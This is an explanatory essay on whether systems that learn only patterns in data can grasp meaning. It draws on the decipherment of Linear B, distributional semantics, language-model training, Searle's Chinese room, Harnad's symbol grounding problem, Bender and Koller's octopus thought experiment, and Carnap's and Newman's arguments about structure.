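# Structure without meaning: can a system model its data without grasping what the data refer to?

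## What is the difference between knowing a pattern and knowing what it is about?

A learner can work out how the symbols in a body of data pattern together without being told what any of them stands for. Linguists and philosophers of language have long asked how much such a learner knows about the things the data describe. The question has become practical with large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text and now write fluently on almost any subject. Some researchers hold that these models manipulate symbols without grasping what the symbols refer to. Others think that knowing a rich enough pattern already amounts to knowing something about the world, or that words have meaning regardless of who or what produces them. The decipherment of the ancient script Linear B illustrates the difference between knowing a pattern and knowing what it is about, because people knew much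 of the script's pattern for years before they knew its meaning.

### Linear B

Palace clerks in Crete and mainland Greece wrote Linear B on clay tablets more than three thousand years ago. Arthur Evans began digging up tablets at Knossos, in Crete, in 1900, but for half a century nobody could read them or identify their language. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* explains what scholars could tell without reading them. The script has 87 phonetic signs, too many for an alphabet and too few for a system with one sign per word, so each sign had to stand for a syllable such as *pa* or *ti*. The tablets were also clearly office records, because numerals and small pictures of animals, people and goods stood beside the words.

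Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, spent the 1940s studying the language of Linear B without guessing at its sounds. According to Chadwick (1970) in *The Decipherment of Linear B*, she began by asking whether words changed their endings to express grammar, marked the plural and distinguished genders. Clerks often added up the numbers on a tablet, and the word in front of the sum had to mean something like "total". Kober showed that this word had two forms, one used for men and one class of animals, the other for women, another class of animals and swords. She could therefore show that the language had grammatical gender without knowing how any of its words were pronounced.

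She also found words that came in sets of three, a short form and two forms longer by one sign. In modern sign numbers, one such set is 08-73-30-12, 08-73-30-41-36 and 08-73-30-41-57. All three forms start with the same three signs, followed by sign 12 in the short form and sign 41 in the longer ones. The University of Cambridge page explains the pattern with the Italian word for "good", which is *buono* in the masculine and *buona* in the feminine. A syllabic script would spell these *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*, so the two final signs would share the consonant *n*. By the same reasoning, signs 12 and 41 probably share a consonant, even if nobody can say which one.

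From such links Kober began a table, later known as "the grid", with signs that share a consonant in the same row and signs that share a vowel in the same column. As Palaima (2017) points out in *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G.F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis, Decipherment*, Kober was the first to use it, and by her death in 1950 she had placed about twenty signs correctly without publicly proposing a sound for any of them. Popular accounts tend to credit the grid to Michael Ventris, the English architect who completed the decipherment. How exactly Kober found the inflections remained unclear for seventy years, until Davis and Bronzo (2023), in *Deciphering Kober's Contribution to the Decipherment of Linear B*, reconstructed her steps from her archive.

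Ventris enlarged the grid with other kinds of evidence. Signs 08 and 38 were common at the start of words and rare inside them, as plain vowels are in a syllabic script. A word that begins with a vowel needs a vowel sign, while a vowel inside a word usually shares a sign with the consonant before it. Spelling mistakes also helped. One clerk had written a name with sign 38 and then corrected it to 28, which suggested that the two sounded alike. By September 1951 the grid had five vowel columns and fifteen consonant rows, but Ventris had no secure sound for any of them. The following February he tried out some sounds, guided mostly by a mistaken belief that the language was related to Etruscan. He got the vowels right, but only about six of the fifteen consonant rows were right or nearly so. Chadwick judged that Ventris had placed the signs relative to one another much more accurately than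 that, since a row could contain the right signs even if he had given it the wrong consonant.

In June 1952, Ventris found a way to assign sounds to the signs, in a note he introduced as a frivolous digression. He guessed that Kober's sets of three were place names with their adjectives, as "Athens" goes with "Athenian". He added three guesses about sounds. Sign 08 was probably *a*, because it began so many words. Signs 06 and 37 resembled signs in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read, and if they also shared their sounds, 06 was *na* and 37 was *ti*. Sign 30 was in the same row of the grid as 06 and the same column as 37, so it had to be *ni*.

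The harbour town of Knossos was Amnisos, which a syllabic script would spell *a-mi-ni-so*. Taking 08 as *a* and 30 as *ni*, Ventris looked for a word of the form 08-?-30-? and found only one, 08-73-30-12. That made 12 *so* and 73 *mi*, and the grid already put 73 in the same column as *ni*. Another common word was 70-52-12. Sign 52 was *no*, because it shared a row with *ni* and a column with *so*, and 70 also ended in *o*. A Cretan place called *?o-no-so* is hard to read as anything but Knossos.

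Greek words then began to appear, to Ventris's surprise. Kober's two forms of "total" read *to-so* and *to-sa*, the masculine and feminine of a Greek word for "so much". The best confirmation came in 1953, from a tablet newly found at Pylos, on the mainland. It has the word *ti-ri-po-de*, Greek for "two tripods", next to a drawing of a three-legged vessel and the numeral 2.

The place names supplied sounds, but Ventris and his collaborator John Chadwick could get from sounds to meanings only because they could draw on Greek. Scholars can also sound out Etruscan inscriptions, since the alphabet is a version of the Greek one, but no known language is close enough to explain the words, and most of what the texts mean is still uncertain. Chadwick also points out that people could come to understand a text without learning the sound of a single sign. Scholars had identified the Linear B words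 for "total" and "children" this way, from their position next to sums and pictures of women. Because the pictures and numerals gave scholars clues to what the tablets were about from the start, Linear B illustrates the difference between structure and meaning well but cannot show how much anyone could have learned from structure alone.

The case illustrates several terms. *Structure* is the pattern of relations among items, regardless of what the items are, and the grid of 1951 was almost purely structure. *Form* is the observable side of a language, its marks or sounds and the ways they combine. *Reference* is the relation between an expression or inner state and the thing in the world it stands for, as between *ko-no-so* and the town of Knossos. An *anchor* is a symbol whose referent comes from outside the structure, as with the place names. *Grounding* is whatever connects symbols or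 inner states to the things they are about, which was daily life in the town for a clerk at Knossos and is, for a modern reader, the pictures and a Greek vocabulary that generations of speakers passed down.

Two further terms, *standing meaning* and *communicative intent*, divide what people usually mean by "meaning". Standing meaning is what words mean by the conventions of the language, whoever uses them. Communicative intent is what a writer or speaker wants to get across on one occasion. One Pylos tablet, in Chadwick's translation, lists fourteen women as "slaves of the priestess on account of sacred gold". Anyone with a good enough dictionary can work out the standing meaning of those words, but not which priestess it was, what the gold was, or what transaction the clerk wanted to record. The clerk knew and expected any reader to know as well, but the communicative intent is now almost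 certainly lost for good.

### Learning words from the company they keep

While Kober was sorting signs by their neighbours, linguists were starting to treat whole words similarly. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) defined an element's distribution as the sum of all the environments in which it occurs, and argued that a linguist could describe a language completely in those terms, without appealing to meaning. He proposed that meaning nonetheless correlates with distribution, so that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their environments tend to differ. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost all the same sentences, except those that contrast the two words. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share some sentences, but not the ones about having one's eyes examined.

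This was a claim about differences between words. Harris denied that form and meaning have identical structures, and pointed out that a person's stock of meanings grows and changes over the years while their language stays fairly constant.

This tradition takes its slogan from Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Firth's example was "ass", which keeps company with "silly" and "don't be such an". He also observed that "cows" occurs with "milk" and "milking" in English sentences, while "tigresses" and "lionesses" do not. People who quote the line often leave out the rest of the theory. Firth treated habitual company as one of several levels of meaning. He also wanted linguists to record who was speaking, what they were doing and which objects and events around them mattered, so he would have considered a record of text alone incomplete.

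*Distributional learning* is learning about words from the contexts in which they occur. The table below illustrates it with counts from Wikipedia, taken from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). Each number is how many times the column's word occurs within four words of the row's word.

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
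| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

The usual way to compare two rows is the cosine. It is the sum of the products of the rows' matching entries, divided by the product of the rows' lengths, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Rows with the same proportions score 1, and rows with no contexts in common score 0.

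- Cherry and strawberry: 27,004 / (442.9 × 62.9) ≈ 0.97
- Cherry and digital: 19,879 / (442.9 × 2,372.5) ≈ 0.02

The textbook's five columns were chosen for teaching, so the contrast is starker than usual. A full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and most of its cells hold zero. Each row is a simple *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents an item so that similar items lie close together.

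If the nine words in the table were replaced with arbitrary code numbers, both scores would stay the same, because the calculation uses only the relations among the words. In that respect it resembles Ventris's unlabelled grid. Jurafsky and Martin give another example. Someone who has never met the word "ongchoi" reads that it is delicious with garlic and good over rice, notices that spinach and chard occur in similar sentences, and correctly concludes that ongchoi is a leafy green. But this reader already knew what spinach was. A learner who didn't could conclude only that "ongchoi" appears in similar sentences to "spinach". It is harder to say whether a vastly larger table would give such a learner something more, and a table with five columns is too small to settle the question.

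### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. In an example from the 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33.

Training begins with a large neural network whose parameters, the numbers inside it, are roughly random. Given some text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The word that actually comes next is the right answer, so nobody has to label anything (Waterloo NLP lecture slides). The error is measured by a formula called cross-entropy. For a single word, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, so a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of about 0.8 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts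 every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and the cycle repeats on more text. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, a model picks a next word according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

Many kinds of knowledge can help a model predict the next word. Grouping roses, dahlias and peonies as flowers helps it continue "with roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", and some arithmetic helps it continue "the square root of 4 is". Jurafsky and Martin conclude that models pick up knowledge of language, concepts and the world by learning to predict words, though they add that vision or interaction with the world can help build more powerful models. Of the three kinds of knowledge, knowledge of the world is the disputed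 one. In 1951, before Linear B was deciphered, a scholar could have learned to fill in the missing sign on a damaged tablet, including the right gender for "total", without knowing that the sign was *so* or that the language was Greek.

The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* treats large language models as a generalisation of distributional learning, in which the lowest layer stores embeddings much like the rows above and the layers on top add grammar and reasoning. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* stresses that next-word prediction, usually called pretraining at this stage, is only the first stage of development. Developers then train the model on large numbers of instructions and good answers, among other things. Many current systems also learn from images or sound. A *text-only model*, which has had none of that, is the clearest test of what can be learned from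 form alone, and most of the philosophical argument is about such models.

### Words that refer, systems that refer, systems that understand

Whether a language model "means anything" is several questions in one. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) focus on whether the model's words refer to things or only look like words that refer. They illustrate the difference with a pair of cases adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In the first, ants crossing the sand happen to trace the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, a student taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke is mistaken about Peano, because Gödel proved this, and he can only be mistaken about Peano if his word "Peano" refers to Peano. The ants have made no mistake, because their trail is not about anyone.

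Whether a model itself refers to anything is a separate question from whether its words do. The philosopher Saul Kripke drew this distinction for human speakers in 1977. Suppose a woman sees a stranger across the street, mistakes him for her neighbour Jones, and remarks that Jones has a new coat. The name "Jones" refers to Jones, but the woman is using it to talk about the stranger. This second kind of reference, by a speaker, seems to require something like an intention. One could therefore hold that a model's words refer while denying that the model does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question about the model open.

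Understanding a word is different from using a word that has a meaning or refers to something. A singer who has learned an aria by ear, in a language she does not speak, produces meaningful words but understands none of them. Luke is an intermediate case. He has read only one sentence about Peano, which was false, and he could not tell Peano from Gödel. If his word refers to Peano anyway, reference requires very little knowledge of the thing referred to. Understanding seems to require more, such as drawing the right inferences, noticing when a claim cannot be true, or recognising the thing on meeting it, and people have these abilities in different degrees. A model's words might therefore refer to things even if the model understands those words poorly.

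Readers complicate the question because they are very good at finding meaning. In 1930 the Swedish archaeologist Axel Persson read a form of the name Poseidon in some marks on the rim of a jar from Asine, in southern Greece. Ventris later examined the jar and concluded that the marks were not writing, perhaps only a doodle. If Ventris was right, any meaning they had came from Persson. Chadwick also recalls an early decipherer named Gordon, who gave the wrong meaning to tablets that did have one. Gordon translated palace inventories as elegiac poems, and he turned one tablet upside down to do it, so that he took part of a chariot for a vase pouring out liquid.

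The tablets' meaning came from the clerks and their language, and it would have been there even if nobody had ever dug the tablets up. But the clay had no thoughts about chariots, while a clerk could think about them without anyone interpreting the clerk. Philosophers call the clerk's kind of meaning original and the tablet's kind derived. A sentence from a language model might be like the marks on the jar at Asine, with only the meaning that readers give it. It might be like a tablet, with a meaning that derives from the people who wrote the training text and that holds whether or not anyone reads the output. Or the system might be like the clerk, with original meaning of its own. A reader's strong impression that the sentence means something is poor evidence for choosing among these, since Persson had the same impression of the marks on the jar.

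Four questions about such systems are still open. The first is whether recovering the structure of a body of data is ever enough for meaning. A much-discussed thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable is supposed to show that it is not, but the answer may depend partly on whether the structure has symmetries, which are ways of swapping its items that leave every relation unchanged. The second is whether a system could have an excellent model of its data that is about nothing, or use words that refer with hardly any model behind them. The third is whether, if structure is not enough, interaction with the world or other kinds of data, such as images, could supply what is missing. The fourth is what anyone could observe that would distinguish a system with only structure from one that also has meaning.

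## Why do some argue that structure can never yield meaning?

The best-known arguments that structure is never enough for meaning are thought experiments about someone who handles symbols skilfully without knowing what they stand for. The earliest, in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), concerns a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) compares a system that has only symbols to a person learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) (2020) describes an octopus that eavesdrops on messages in English. The three arguments rest on different assumptions about how well a system could perform without meaning, and they face different objections, though people often treat them as one argument.

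### The Chinese room

Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, was responding to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never states this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that a program like this literally understood the story, a view Searle called "strong AI".

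Searle imagined doing the program's job by hand, locked in a room and knowing no Chinese. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the symbols he returns answers. Eventually the rules become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, equally well. He understands the English stories but has no idea that the Chinese ones are about restaurants.

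The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer program consists entirely of formal operations, which identify symbols by their shape alone.
2. A person could carry out any such program, even one whose answers match a native speaker's, without understanding Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.
4. Therefore, running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program.

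Searle wrote that the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", and that any meaning they seem to have comes from the people who write the program and interpret its output. The room's answers therefore have only derived meaning, like the Linear B tablets, and the man in the room means nothing by them. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine, and he thought it an empirical question whether something made of other materials could have the same powers. His wider target, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, was functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, not because of what it is made of.

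Most of the dispute is about the third premise. According to the "systems reply", the man is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and symbols and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

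McCarthy (1980), one of the pioneers of AI, rejected this answer in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He called the man Mr Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does if certain other conditions for understanding are met. In a *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), he compared the man to a computer running an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. An interpreter can run a chess program without containing any rules of chess, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nothing in the computer plays chess.

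Searle had already considered the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also complained that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding was that it gave the right answers, when the dispute was about whether right answers are enough. The complaint is fair, but his own description also assumes a disputed point, since a defender of the systems reply would deny that the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle comes next. The man's ignorance proves that someone can run a program without sharing in any understanding that results, but it doesn't prove that no understanding results.

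The same disagreement arises over a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle has the man run this program with water pipes and valves, one connection for each synapse, and concludes that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, even taken together. He argues that the pipes copy only the formal pattern of the firings and lack the brain's power to cause understanding. Someone who thinks understanding depends only on the pattern will reject this, and the thought experiment gives them no independent reason to accept it.

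The "robot reply" addresses grounding more directly. It puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that the symbols depend on what is in front of the robot. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough, because the robot adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this, and the camera input is just more symbols to him.

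Harnad, a cognitive scientist, accepts Searle's conclusion about purely verbal programs but thinks the argument fails for robots. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) reasons that Searle can take the place of a chatbot because a program is the same no matter who or what runs it. This is not true of sensing and moving. A camera turns light into signals, and a man shuffling symbols in a room does not do that, however good his rules are. He has therefore not become the robot, and his failure to understand does not show that the robot fails too. Searle considers only what reaches the man. If what a symbol is about depends partly on how it got there, the symbols from the camera could be about the things in front of it even though the man has never heard of the camera.

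### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad asks where symbols could get their meaning, if not from the people who interpret them. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each unknown word leads to more unknown words, which he calls a merry-go-round. He considered this difficult but not hopeless for someone learning Chinese as a second language, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. He thought it impossible for someone with no first language, and he compared a system that has only symbols to such a learner.

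He reasons that a symbol's shape is arbitrary and so gives no clue to what it stands for. A definition connects it to other symbols, whose shapes are just as arbitrary. A learner who follows definitions therefore only ever reaches more symbols, so at least some symbols must get their meaning in another way.

Harnad proposed that words first get their meaning through the senses. A child who sees many horses learns to detect the features that distinguish them from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name for whatever has those features. The child learns "stripes" in the same way. Definitions can then add new words, so a child who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes could recognise one at first sight. Only a small part of the vocabulary may need to come from the senses. Harnad's *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* cites dictionary research suggesting that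 as few as 1,000 words could be enough to define all the others. His proposal is therefore consistent with people understanding many words for things they have never seen.

A better objection is that a learner, unlike a dictionary, can count which words occur together, guess at a pattern and correct the guess, as Kober did with the endings of Linear B. Ordinary text also contains much more than definitions. The order and frequency of words in stories, recipes and timetables depend partly on what happens in the world. Harnad anticipated some of this in a footnote, writing that the task would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese literature. But he gave no separate argument for that, and the merry-go-round shows only that no single definition leads out of language. A whole literature could still have a pattern that fits only one arrangement of things, much as an unlabelled sketch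 of a coastline may match only one stretch of a map. It is less clear what would serve as the map for a learner that has only text.

Harnad aimed his 1990 argument at symbol systems, which combine symbols by explicit rules. He thought that neural networks were not symbol systems and did not face the problem. This exemption matters more now because today's language models are neural networks. But he had in mind networks that learned to name things from their sensory appearance, and he has not extended the exemption to text-only models. He now describes language models as "cheating" because they find patterns in a vast amount of text by people whose words are grounded. He accepts that someone can learn a new word from such a model, as from a dictionary, if they already understand the words in the explanation.

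His argument does not imply that systems without grounding will perform poorly. He wrote in 1990 that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the human mind, and that a program that does its job doesn't need meanings of its own. But he suspected that grounding might also improve performance, especially in robots.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller do expect poor performance. They wanted to show why it was a mistake to say that language models such as BERT and GPT-2 understood text, as researchers had begun to do. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands, who type messages to each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Eventually it gets lonely, cuts the cable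 and starts answering A in B's place.

Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus does not know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but it has noticed that B often responded to similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would give itself away at this point.

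Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. Each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression with something a speaker can use it to communicate, and to understand an expression is to work out i from e. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their standing meanings. These also connect to things outside language, since there must be some way to interpret them, such as checking a sentence's truth against a model of the world. The training data of a text-only model contain expressions but no intents or standing meanings, so Bender and Koller conclude that such a model cannot learn either relation, no matter how much text it gets.

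By definition, text alone never displays the second member of a pair. But the conclusion that structure can never yield meaning also needs the premise that a learner could not infer the second member from the first, which does not follow from the definition. Kober inferred links between signs that no tablet displays, but those links were still structure, so the premise may be right. Researchers have since tried to prove or disprove formal versions of it.

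Bender and Koller focus on this premise in two smaller thought experiments. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but sees none of the programs' inputs or outputs. It is then asked to execute a program. In the second, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photos, with nothing connecting the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous because the training data lack what the tests require.

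Bender and Koller concede, however, that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from real code on GitHub, because it includes unit tests, which specify the output that a piece of code should give for a certain input. They add that a human developer would first have to equip the learner to identify and interpret unit tests. That step seems unnecessary, since unit tests are themselves code, and anything that predicts code well has to learn how they relate to the code they test. English has similar passages, such as sums with their answers or a description of a scene followed by questions about it. The octopus also has some evidence besides form, because it knows when each message arrives and could notice which words are common in the morning or in winter.

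Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. Toddlers learn a new word from someone who is attending to the same object as they are, but not from a voice behind a screen. In another experiment, infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief play with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings are good evidence that children need other people to learn a language, but weaker evidence about learners in general. The Mandarin experiment, for instance, tested whether infants could distinguish sounds, which is a matter of form rather than meaning. If infants cannot learn even form from passive exposure, their failure to learn meaning that way may be due to how they learn, not what the exposure contains.

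Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. But memorising is not the only alternative to understanding. A pocket calculator correctly answers sums that nobody has entered before, without having memorised the answers or, on most views, understanding the sums.

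In *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), Julian Michael, a language researcher sympathetic to much of the argument, stresses that the catapult and the bear illustrate what the octopus lacks and are not a diagnostic test for it. Bender confirmed this reading in an online chat at the conference where she and Koller presented their paper. Michael also explains that many AI researchers were unconvinced because, if the test consists entirely of producing text, a learner could in principle acquire the exact function that maps A's messages to B's replies. Bender and Koller claim only that the system would eventually fail some test, so passing any particular test cannot refute them. Searle, by contrast, assumes that the room passes every test, so no evidence about performance can count against him.

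How much the prediction rules out therefore depends on how its defenders respond when a system succeeds. By 2020, some systems had already learned to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller acknowledge that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be correct for translation, but someone could say the same about every task, and then no performance would count as evidence. Michael warns sceptics against this, but agrees that a fluent answer is weak evidence on its own, because people find meaning in text so readily.

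### Three plus five, and a bear

Bender and Koller tried their examples on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They entered a plea for help from someone facing a bear with only some sticks, and GPT-2 produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a short scene in which a survivalist begins advising a man called Robinson, and used GPT-2 to generate five continuations. In one, the survivalist recommends punching the bear and running to the store. In another, he tells Robinson to place the sticks over his head so that his heart will stop and he will feel no fear.

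Bender and Koller also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

Michael thought these tests unfair even to GPT-2. The octopus is tested on what it has practised, which is replying as B would. GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and a web page that contains "three plus five equals" may well be a story or a joke. What is likely in text can also differ from what is true, because people seldom write down the obvious. They write "pigs fly" more readily than "pigs walk", for example. A model could therefore have the relevant knowledge and still give a wrong continuation, because the task gives it no reason to use that knowledge.

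GPT-3, the next model in the series, disproved the claim about arithmetic within the year. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave it several of the prompts, and Michael reports that it got the sums right and produced reasonable advice about the bear. Michael was not very impressed by the advice, which took careful prompting to obtain and resembled what the US National Park Service tells visitors. But GPT-3 was trained only on text, which made it a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense, and OpenAI had trained it before their paper came out, so it could not have learned the answers from the paper.

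Chatbots of 2025 and 2026 handle both examples easily, but their success is harder to interpret. Their training text almost certainly includes the octopus paper, GPT-2's failed answers and years of discussion about what a good answer would be. Most were also trained on instructions, and many on images, so they are no longer in the octopus's position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model that runs code and is shown whether it works gets a kind of feedback the octopus never had, although most of it arrives as text.

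Unfamiliar variants of a task are more informative than the original examples, because the model's training data cannot have included the answers. In a 2024 test that van Duijn and colleagues describe, GPT-4 correctly decoded messages in a simple code 51 per cent of the time when the message was a likely English sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely one. The code was equally simple in both cases. Newer models that reason step by step before answering do much better, but likely messages are still easier for them. Research from 2025 found that language models do arithmetic using many rules of thumb, each for a narrow pattern of numbers, rather than one general method.

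These results suggest that models have learned more than Bender and Koller expected, but that what they have learned depends more on familiar text than a person's grasp of the same task would. The results don't affect the claim about definitions, because Searle and Harnad would say that a model's symbols mean nothing to it even if it decoded every message perfectly.

### What language researchers think

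In 2022, Michael and several colleagues surveyed language researchers on this and other disputed questions. About half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to van Duijn and colleagues, who in 2026 still describe the field as deeply divided. The respondents were probably disagreeing about several different things. Someone convinced that the octopus could never learn what "coconut" refers to might still agree with the statement if they count drawing correct inferences about coconuts as non-trivial understanding. Someone else might reject it because they agree with Searle about programs in general, in which case adding images or a robot body would not change their mind.

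## Does a pattern of relations fix what its terms stand for?

Harnad's dictionary learner can't work out what the words mean because each definition leads only to more symbols. But a person can sometimes match a whole network of connections to the world even when no single connection would be enough. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the classic example, an unlabelled railway map, in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928).

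### The unlabelled railway map

Carnap imagines a map of the railways of Europe and Asia, with a dot for each station and a line for each stretch of track. The map has no names, and its distances and shapes are too distorted to be a guide, but its connections are correct. He asks whether someone could work out which dot is which station by inspecting the actual railways.

He suggests starting with the junctions where the most lines meet. If there are twenty junctions of eight lines each, one can count the stations along each line before the next junction. Two junctions are very unlikely to share all eight numbers. If they do, one can compare how many lines meet at their neighbours and which neighbours are directly connected. Once one dot has been named, the others are easy to name, because only a few stations are next to it.

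If two stations can't be told apart by their relations within the entire network, Carnap adds roads and telephone lines, then relations of population, climate and history. He thought that science could not distinguish two places that matched in every relation known to it. A man in one of them couldn't distinguish it by saying "I am here, not there", because a man just like him would be saying the same thing in the other.

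Carnap wanted to show that science can identify individual things without anyone pointing at them. Because people's experiences differ so much, he thought only the structure of those experiences could be objective. He concluded that every scientific statement could in principle be a statement about structure.

### Counting the ways a map can fit

Two structures are *isomorphic* if there is a one-to-one matching of their items that preserves every relation. If R is the relation in one structure and S the relation in the other, the matching f must satisfy:

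R(x, y) if and only if S(f(x), f(y))

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928), the mathematician Max Newman gives the example of a drawing with a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although a line of ink is nothing like knowing someone.

A *symmetry*, or automorphism, is an isomorphism from a structure to itself. It rearranges the items but keeps every connection as it was. Leaving every item in place also counts as a symmetry. A map can fit a network of the same structure in as many ways as the map has symmetries. If f is one matching that works, then applying a symmetry of the map first and f second also gives a matching that works, and every such matching arises this way.

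A map might show a line of three stations as three unlabelled dots joined in a row. There are six ways to match the dots to the stations, and two of them preserve the connections. The middle dot must be the middle station, because only that station has two neighbours, but either end dot could be either end station. An anchor at one end, such as a station's name printed on the map, identifies all three dots, while an anchor in the middle adds no information.

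A network with a hub and three branches of one, two and three stations has seven stations in all. There are 5,040 ways to match them to seven dots on a map, but only one preserves the connections. This map needs no anchors because the hub is the only station where three lines meet, the branches all differ in length, and a station's distance from the hub fixes its place on its branch.

A ring of four terms, which Newman mentions in a footnote, needs two anchors, meaning terms whose referents are already fixed. One anchor leaves the direction around the ring open. A second anchor settles the direction if it is next to the first, but not if it is opposite.

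| Network | Possible matchings | Matchings that preserve the connections | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of three | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Ring of four | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| Hub with branches of one, two and three | 5,040 | 1 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is slightly misleading, because whoever solves the puzzle knows that the map shows railways and can compare it with the real network. Carnap replaces the real network with a second map that has all the names on it, because actual railways are hard to survey. When he adds roads and telephone lines, he leaves off their names as well, but he assumes that looking at the geography would show which diagram belonged to which network. Without that assumption, the seven dots could equally represent seven people who know one another in the same pattern.

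### Newman's objection

Newman asked how much anyone would know if they had the pattern but no such relation to compare it with. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*, published the year before. Russell held that we can infer the structure of the outside world from our perceptions, but not its qualities. When we hear notes of different pitches, for instance, we can infer that their causes form a series in some respect, but not in which respect. Newman compared this knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

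He found the idea attractive but thought it failed if structure was literally all we knew. We would then know only that some relation arranges the things in the world into a certain structure, W, and that is true of any collection with the right number of things.

The proof takes a few lines. Choose any seven objects, say a teapot, the Danube, a left shoe and four pebbles. Pair each of them with one of the seven dots on the map of the hub. Then define a relation by stipulating that two objects are "linked" whenever a line joins their dots. The teapot, the Danube and the rest now form a hub with branches of one, two and three. In symbols, if π is the pairing and R is the relation on the map, the new relation is

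R′ = {(π(x), π(y)) : (x, y) ∈ R}

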